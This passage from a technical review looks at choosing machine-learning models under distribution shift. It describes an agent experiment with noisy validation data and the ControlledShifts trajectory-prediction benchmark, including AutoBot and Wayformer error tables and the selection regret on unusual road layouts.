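Lu and colleagues also tested the programs the agents kept at successive rounds, without showing the agents the results. These scores can show whether the final program was worse than an earlier one, but not the full selection regret, because a program that the system rejected might have scored higher on the test. A graded version of the experiment could use noise levels of 0 and 10 per cent for training, 25 per cent for validation and 50 per cent for testing. Comparing the programs chosen this way with those chosen on noise-free validation cases would show whether moderate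 noise helps selection.

### Predicting the paths of cars

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) also kept validation data close to training data in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, a benchmark for programs that predict where vehicles will go. They divided about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three ways, each time setting aside 15 per cent for testing and drawing the training and validation scenes from the rest. The first test set contains the scenes with the most background road users that don't affect the car, and the researchers removed those road users. The second contains the scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance, and the third contains scenes with unusual road layouts.

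They also trained every model on a random split of the same scenes, where errors changed by less than 1 per cent on average between validation and test. The larger changes under the three shifts are therefore probably due to the shifts rather than chance differences between the sets.

Each model predicts six possible paths. The table gives the average distance in metres between the car's actual final position and the closest of the six predictions.

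| Shift | AutoBot, validation | Wayformer, validation | AutoBot, test | Wayformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background road users | 2.63 | 2.43 | 3.34 | 2.94 |
| Safety relevance | 2.76 | 2.11 | 3.35 | 2.36 |
| Road layout | 2.53 | 2.72 | 3.46 | 2.93 |

These were the two best models by this measure in all six sets. Selection on clean validation data led to the right choice for the first two shifts, but for new road layouts it led to AutoBot, with a regret of 0.52 metres.

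A different error measure would have avoided this mistake. With a penalty for low confidence in the closest path, Wayformer led on road layouts in both validation (3.20 against 3.22) and the test (3.45 against 4.15). But its validation lead was tiny, and the researchers trained each model only once per split, so another run might have reversed it. AutoBot had the lowest collision rate in both validation and the test under every shift, so developers who chose a model by its validation collision rate would also have chosen the best one in the test.

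A basic model that ignores the map and other traffic had a slightly smaller error on the unusual road layouts than on the validation data. Many of these layouts are long, straight roads, so they are not necessarily harder.

ControlledShifts can show how well clean validation works under three different shifts, but not whether intermediate validation would work better. For two of the shifts, dividing the same scenes differently could test this. ControlledShifts already ranks scenes by the number of background road users or by safety relevance, and uses 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for testing. A new split could use the lowest 70 per cent of the ranking for training, the next 15 per cent for validation and the same top 15 per cent for testing. This would need no new recordings, but the models would no longer train on any scenes from the 15 per cent just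 below the test set, which might lower their test scores. A fair comparison would therefore use the same trained models and choose among them twice, once with scenes held back from the lowest 70 per cent and once with the intermediate scenes.
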